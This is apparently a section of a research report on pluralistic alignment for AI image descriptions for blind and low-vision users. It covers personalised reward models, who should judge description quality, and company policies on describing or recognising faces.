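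On a question about the experience of being in the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. On questions about topics such as immigration policy, they were significantly closer in 27 of 48. One answer began by regretting that the speaker could not "visually observe the nuances" of the US-Mexican border, though blind people would presumably raise other points about immigration.

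Current models write far better, but they may still not know what BLV people prefer. Wang and colleagues blame the training text, which contains plenty of writing about blind people but seldom reveals that an author is blind. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that a group label alone is weak evidence of the range of opinions within the group, and it describes methods that put real people's judgments in the prompt. A few dozen BLV ratings, used as examples, would give a model some evidence beyond the word "blind".

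### Reward models for groups and individuals

Researchers have built the same ideas into reward models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes two main designs. One sorts raters into groups, by their traits or by how they vote, and trains a reward model for each. The other gives everybody a personal reward model but builds it from shared parts, because nobody supplies enough labels to train a whole model. In a simple version, user $u$'s score for text $y$ is

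$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u1}\,r_1(x,y) + w_{u2}\,r_2(x,y) + \dots,$$

where everyone shares the component scores $r_1, r_2, \dots$ and only the weights are personal. Suppose a long description beats a short one by 2 points on thoroughness and loses by 3 points on speed. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 puts the long one ahead by 1 point and would choose it 73% of the time. A user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 puts it 1.5 points behind and would choose it 18% of the time.

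A few choices may be enough to identify a new user's type. Suppose there are two known, equally common types of user, one that chooses the longer text 80% of the time and one that chooses it 30% of the time. If a new user chooses it in four of five comparisons, there is a 94% chance that they belong to the first type.

The data must already include the relevant types of rater, though. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) represents a new user as a mixture of earlier raters and picks the comparisons that best reveal whom the person resembles. If all the earlier raters were sighted and liked commentary on charts, every mixture of them would predict that a blind user likes it too, even after the user answered five well-chosen questions. *P-GenRM* (2026) would have the same problem because it groups earlier users into prototypes to help newcomers.

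Group models have a different weakness. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that they rely on stable, coherent groups. The BLV listeners in the audio description study by Venugopalan and colleagues chose the AI version almost as often as the professional one, particularly for travel, nature and instructional videos. A model given only the fact that a listener was BLV would have predicted their choices barely better than chance.

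Other preferences are more widely shared. In *Say It My Way* (2026), blind participants found positions such as "top left of the image" hard to act on, and a group model could learn this preference. One participant wanted to hear a cabinet's style and colour before its layout, which belongs in a personal model or a saved setting.

Small groups can also disappear from the results. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) had to drop or merge groups to get stable answers, and ended up with 13 groups that did not include every respondent. If a team merged four people with low vision into a group of 16 blind people, the result would mostly describe the blind people.

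Recent tests of these methods use other kinds of data:

| Work | What it needs from BLV raters | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gordon and colleagues | Many raters, with repeated ratings from each | Toxic comments |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Ratings and a short survey from each rater | Toxic comments |
| *One Adapts to Any* (2026) | A varied pool, then a few choices per new user | Chatbot conversations and summaries of Reddit posts |
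| *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) | The same | Conversations, summaries and simulated users |
| *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) | Earlier choices by each user | Constructed and simulated users |

The real people in these tests often gave far more labels than a BLV volunteer could. The 40 Reddit raters in *One Adapts to Any* labeled about 3,750 pairs each, which would take over 90 hours at 90 seconds a pair. The people in its conversation data averaged six conversations each, which is closer to what a BLV project could collect, but that dataset needed 1,287 people.

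PAVE is the closest existing system for BLV users, and Li and colleagues reward every answer by the same six criteria, regardless of who asked. A sensible next test would compare a personal reward model with two much simpler alternatives on new choices by BLV people: a model trained on all BLV labels, and a setting that lets users choose short or detailed descriptions. With only a few dozen raters, the setting could easily perform best.

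## Whose judgment should count, and for what

Suppose a blind guest at a friend's party hears an unfamiliar voice near the window, takes a photo and asks an app, "Who's over there?" The photo shows one stranger. A model could give any of these replies:

| Type of reply | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Short | Someone is standing by the window, looking at a phone. |
| Appearance | A person with brown skin, a shaved head and silver earrings is leaning on a walking stick by the window. They're wearing a dark green suit and looking at a phone. |
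| Identity | A disabled Black woman in her forties is standing alone by the window. She looks bored. |
| Name | That's Dana Cole, a solicitor. |

The guest, a sighted contractor and the stranger might each pick a different reply. Hiring more raters wouldn't remove this disagreement, because the three have different things at stake.

### Users' authority over usefulness

One view is that blind and low-vision (BLV) users should have the final say on whether a description is useful, because they listen to it and live with the consequences. Sighted people have also misjudged what BLV users find useful, for example about commentary on charts. At the party, only the guest knows whether the aim is to find a friend, join a conversation or find out how formal the evening is. A contractor who finds the short reply neater has no good reason to overrule a guest who wants to hear about the suit.

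Blind users should still choose between replies, but a sighted checker should first tell them what each one left out. Otherwise, they may not know that a reply omitted something important. For example, a guest may be satisfied with a short reply that doesn't mention someone is leaning on a stick, then ask that person to dance.

It is harder to say which users have this authority. The guest who took the photo clearly does. A blind rater who judges the same photo later is only a proxy. The rater's opinion on wordiness deserves more weight than their opinion on whether this guest needed to know about the earrings.

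Usefulness also can't be the only criterion. The guest might find the identity reply the most useful of the four, even though the model guessed the stranger's race, gender, age, disability and mood.

### Dividing the criteria by ability

Sightation and VL-Guide assign many of their criteria to the raters considered able to judge them. This works well for details like the colour of a suit, because a sighted contractor can check it and a screen reader user can judge whether it was worth mentioning.

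Nobody in the labelling process can judge some claims about a stranger in a photo, such as whether the person is a woman, disabled or bored. A contractor can see a walking stick, but the stranger may be using it because of a sprained ankle. If three contractors all accept "woman", their agreement shows only that they made the same assumption.

Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, separate three questions that are easy to run together here:

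- Does the software classify the image correctly by its own technical standard?
- Is the category stable enough, and visible enough, for anyone to read it off a photo?
- Is it relevant and appropriate to mention it in this situation?

Software can detect a wheelchair reliably, and a wheelchair is plainly a physical object. Mentioning it may still draw needless attention to someone's disability, or it may be essential to understanding the picture. The same is true of a walking stick. A contractor who marks a description as accurate confirms that the object is in the picture, but not that the description should mention it.

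Being able to check a fact doesn't give someone the right to decide whether to reveal it. A contractor who knew Dana Cole could confirm the name, but that would be no reason for the app to announce it.

Dividing the criteria also leaves open how to combine them. If the suit is really dark blue, a rule that always puts correctness first would pick the short reply over the one that describes appearance, though the guest would hardly care about the suit's shade. Failing to mention a step in front of the window would be a far more serious error for the guest.

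### Listeners who are also in the picture

The stranger in the photo has no say in either arrangement. *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) explored how people in photos want to be described, through interviews with 25 screen reader users who were people of colour, non-binary or transgender. These participants could speak both as people who listen to descriptions and as people whom others describe.

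As listeners, participants wanted to know more about other people's appearance than descriptions usually included. Nineteen wanted this when the conversation was about identity, and about half wanted it to "read a room", meaning to judge how openly to talk or to find people with similar experiences. One woman learned only by chance that a coworker was Black, and thought they might have talked about race much sooner if she had known. A guest at a party could easily want to know this for the same reason.

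As people in photos, they had more to lose. Nineteen knew that others had misrepresented them, and 13 of these said it had affected them badly. This was true of nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants and four of the 17 people of colour. (Three people belonged to both groups.)

Of the 21 participants who regularly posted photos with descriptions, 20 described their clothes and 17 mentioned things like canes and guide dogs. Only three regularly gave their race, gender and disabilities, and even they didn't do so every time. Most assumed their friends already knew what they looked like. Eleven of the others said they would consider describing their appearance if a photo were public.

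So the same people wanted to hear more about others than they usually said about themselves. This is reasonable, but it complicates collecting preference labels. If a team asked these 25 people to choose a reply for the party photo, their answers could depend on whether they imagined being the guest or the stranger, so the team would have to specify which in the instructions.

They agreed much more on wording. When a describer can't ask the person in the photo, 24 of the 25 preferred concrete details such as skin tone, hair and clothes to labels for race, gender or disability. That favours the appearance reply over the identity one. But two participants thought a describer who had made an assumption should share it, since a sighted viewer would make one too. Some non-binary and transgender participants wanted describers to recognise their gender. Another participant wondered what "medium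 skin tone" means to someone who has never perceived colour.

Bennett and colleagues recruited through the first author's contacts, including leaders of activist groups, so their participants were probably more used to discussing these questions than most screen reader users. Their near-unanimity might not hold in a broader sample, but it is striking because they disagreed about so much else.

### Why "just describe what is visible" is harder than it sounds

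Describing appearance lets blind guests draw their own conclusions, as sighted guests do, and leaves strangers free to define themselves. Hanley and colleagues accept this argument but point out that someone still has to choose which details to mention. A sighted person picks up gender from many small cues, often without being able to list them. A listener who hears only "person" and "red nail polish" may read far too much into the polish.

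The choice of details also depends on what describers find remarkable. Where nearly everyone has similar skin, people may not think to mention it. Contractors asked for the most noticeable features could therefore mention the stranger's brown skin but not the skin color of the white guests beside them. Several of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed worried that listeners already assume everyone is white, cisgender and non-disabled unless told otherwise. A model trained on such labels would reinforce that assumption even if every sentence it wrote was true. The remedy is to apply the same rule to everyone in the photo.

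Hanley and colleagues compared how Facebook and two American museums handled these choices. The table shows how each organization's policy, as of 2021, would apply to the stranger at the party.

| Detail | Facebook's automatic alt text | Cooper Hewitt museum | Museum of Contemporary Art Chicago |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin tone | No public policy | Yes, if clearly visible | Yes, if clearly visible |
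| Race | Only if the software is very confident | If known and verified | If obvious and known |
| Gender | Never | If "clearly performed and/or verifiable" | If needed, evident and verifiable |
| Age | "Baby" or "child", but not "young" | Yes, in broad terms | Yes, in broad terms |
| Disability | No public policy | Yes, if physical | No stated policy |
| Name | Only if the person has opted in | Perhaps not, for a private person | For recognisable figures |

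To build its first list of tags, Facebook had thirty annotators pick three to ten prominent things in each of a set of randomly selected photos. It took the 200 most common choices but rejected 103 of them because their meaning was disputed, they were hard to define visually, or they were hard for software to learn. Facebook then required a software confidence of about 80% to use one of the remaining 97 tags, and up to 98% for sensitive ones. It was particularly worried that a blind user who couldn't see a mistake might repeat it in an embarrassing comment.

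This caution could leave descriptions with little information. When an artist ran famous photographs through the system, it described one of President Kennedy's car, moments before the assassination, as "Ten people, car." Cooper Hewitt starts from the opposite principle, that describers should share whatever they can see. But the Chicago museum had about 2,500 works to describe, while Facebook received some 350 million images a day.

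An app used at a party has to answer as quickly as Facebook's software did, but current models can write full, careful sentences that once required museum staff. Although better models have weakened the technical reasons for leaving details out of descriptions, a stranger's gender still isn't visible in a photo.

### What AI companies have done about faces

In June 2022, Microsoft stopped offering software that guesses emotion, gender and age to new customers of its general face-analysis service, but kept these functions for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app for blind users. Some of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed had already found the app's guesses hurtful. It had described one participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, as a 35-year-old woman in some photos and a 50-year-old man in others. The exception preserved blind users' access to information, but some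 of that information was wrong in a way that mattered to them.

The Be My Eyes trial of GPT-4V raised the issue on a larger scale. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the trial began in March 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers and had grown to 16,000 by September. Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of their own faces and those of people they met or saw on social media. The app provided these for a time, but then stopped giving them to Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reports that one reason was that some places require consent for using biometric data.

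Many testers were furious. David Redmond, writing for the charity Vision Ireland, described heated arguments in Facebook groups after a "game-changing tool" disappeared. Be My Eyes sided with its users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), stressing that they were asking for descriptions of faces, not the names of strangers. In the party example, the company's position would support something like the appearance reply.

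OpenAI said it was working on a way to describe faces without naming anyone. In internal tests, its model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people. It also refused most questions about sensitive traits, such as age and race, and about things a photo can't show, such as personality. The training examples for this last kind of refusal were written by red teamers, outside experts whom OpenAI had asked to look for harmful behaviour. Other people then reviewed the examples. OpenAI mentions no role for blind testers in this step. It publicly asked whether visually impaired people should "receive special consideration", but left the question open.

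The distinction between describing people and identifying them persists in practice. Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI* says that the app can describe faces but can't identify people, and that face descriptions are unavailable in Illinois for legal reasons. A user in Chicago may therefore get a worse answer than one in New York, regardless of what the user or the person in the image would prefer.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban face recognition databases built without consent, real-time remote identification of people in public, and the use of biometric data to infer sensitive attributes. OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners, but its only example concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement, so it is unclear whether an accessibility app would qualify.

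Meta has come closer to identifying people. In June, Horne (2026) reported in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that the app for Meta's glasses contained inactive face recognition code called NameTag. Meta removed the code after protests, according to SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026). A month later, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that blind people's most common request was to know which people in the room they know. Hutchinson (2026) adds in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* that Bosworth ruled out building a central database of faces.

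Bosworth has an obvious interest in saying this, but it fits what others have found. Participants in Facebook's research had also put face recognition among their top requests. But glasses can't tell a friend from a stranger without analysing the stranger's face as well. They would have to check Dana Cole's face even to say nothing about Dana. Deleting the measurement immediately would reduce the risk, though the stranger would have to trust the company to do it.

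### A broad pool of raters

Perhaps a broad cross-section of people should judge the descriptions, since anyone can end up in a photo. Sighted people sometimes rely on descriptions too. When Facebook's images failed to load for a day in July 2019, many users saw the automatic alt text for the first time and complained that it was vague. The person who posted a photo also has an interest, because an automatic description can change how others understand the photo.

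A representative pool of 1,000 raters would include only about five blind people. All five could want the description to mention a suit in the image and still be heavily outvoted by sighted raters, who can see it. A team that gave the five more weight would have to decide how much, which is what it was supposed to use the pool to determine.

The pool's answer also depends on what the raters have in mind. In a reader poll attached to Horne's article, 68% of 69 votes were against any face recognition in smart glasses, and 14% were for allowing it only if it recognised just people the wearer knew. The poll was small and self-selected, so it is weak evidence of public opinion, and it didn't cover blind wearers. Bennett and colleagues cite research suggesting that passers-by are more sympathetic to this kind of technology when they know it helps a disabled person.

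A broad pool of people is therefore better suited to setting limits on what an app may do than to choosing the best description. Everyone has a stake in whether an app may name strangers or store their faces. But people who would never listen to a description have no good claim to decide which details it should include within those limits, such as whether to mention someone's earrings.

### Letting each user choose

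Since guests want different things, an app could offer several descriptions and let them choose. Cooper Hewitt writes both short and long versions, and screen readers give the short one unless a visitor asks for more. In 2021 Facebook began letting users expand a description, after finding that they wanted more detail about images from friends and family. At the party, the app could give the short reply first and add the appearance details if the guest asked.

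Some preference labels would be unnecessary if sighted people checked each statement about a photo once and marked what kind of detail it gives. An app could then assemble the true statements that a particular user wants. Three lengths and four optional kinds of detail already give $3 \times 2^4 = 48$ possible descriptions of one photo, which is far too many to compare in pairs.

But somebody still has to choose the default, and many people probably never change it. Facebook's finding would be a poor guide for that choice, because a guest may already know what their friends look like and be curious only about the stranger. Some of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed feared that a default that always mentions skin tone would make appearance seem more important than it does to someone glancing at the photo.

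Settings can't resolve conflicts between the guest and the stranger, either. If the guest switches on "gender", the model's guess about the stranger is no more accurate. Of the 25 participants, 24 thought that people should control how AI describes them and be able to opt out. Social networks could offer this by using the pronouns on someone's profile. Offering it at a party is much harder, because the stranger may not know that the photo exists. A sensible fallback is to describe appearance and leave the rest to conversation, since the guest can walk over and ask for a name.

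### Preferences formed by poor tools

A more general worry about relying on what BLV people say they want is that people who have had bad descriptions for years may settle for too little. One study found descriptions on only about 0.1% of images posted on Twitter in 2019. One person told Bennett and colleagues, "I favor something rather than nothing", even if the AI got some people's identities wrong. A guest with that attitude might accept the identity reply because the only alternative they have known is no description. If a team recorded this as a preference, it would be training the model to meet a standard based on poor tools.

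The interviews give this worry some support. Most participants were excited about AI descriptions of appearance at first. After weighing the benefits against the risk of bias, six still wanted companies to release them, nine wanted companies to wait, and ten doubted that the technology was suitable at all. (Fifteen had mentioned AI bias before the interviewer did, so the interviewer hadn't simply put the idea in their heads.)

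However, poor tools haven't made blind people undemanding in general. Facebook's participants asked for face recognition when the company didn't offer it, and the Be My Eyes testers protested because they had lost something better. Past experience also shapes sighted raters' preferences. Many have absorbed the advice to keep alt text short, and few have ever depended on a description. Developers who dismissed blind people's choices as the product of bad experience would end up relying on people with almost no experience.

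Improving the conditions under which people choose makes more sense. A team could let blind and low-vision raters use several kinds of description for a few weeks and tell them how often each kind is wrong before asking which they prefer. It should also offer replies that no current product gives, and let raters answer "none of these". If the guest chose the identity reply over silence but no longer chooses it once the appearance reply is available, the team should train on the later choice.

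### Who should decide what

These arguments support different decision-makers for different parts of a description:

| Criterion | Who can judge it | Who should decide when groups disagree | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether visible details are correct | Sighted people with the photo | Sighted checkers, after a second look | The colour of the suit doesn't depend on what anyone prefers. |
| Whether something important is missing | Sighted people can list omissions, and users know which ones matter | The user, after hearing the list | The guest knows why they asked. |
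| Relevance, length and order | The user who asked, and other BLV people less reliably | The user, with BLV raters choosing the default | They spend the time listening. |
| How sure the model should be before it states something | Sighted people can measure errors, and users know what an error would cost them | The user, unless a mistake could harm someone else | A wrong suit colour and a missed step have very different costs. |
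| Skin tone, hair, clothes and mobility aids | Sighted people for accuracy, users for relevance | The user, with one rule for everyone in the photo | Sighted guests can already see these things. |
| Race, gender, disability and mood | The person in the photo | That person, or a description of appearance if nobody can ask | Everyone else is guessing. |
| A stranger's name | The stranger and people who know them | The stranger | The stranger bears most of the risk, and the guest can ask in person. |
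| Limits on face recognition | The public, including BLV people and others likely to suffer from errors | Lawmakers, after consulting all of these groups | Anyone can end up in a photo, and a majority vote could ignore those most affected. |
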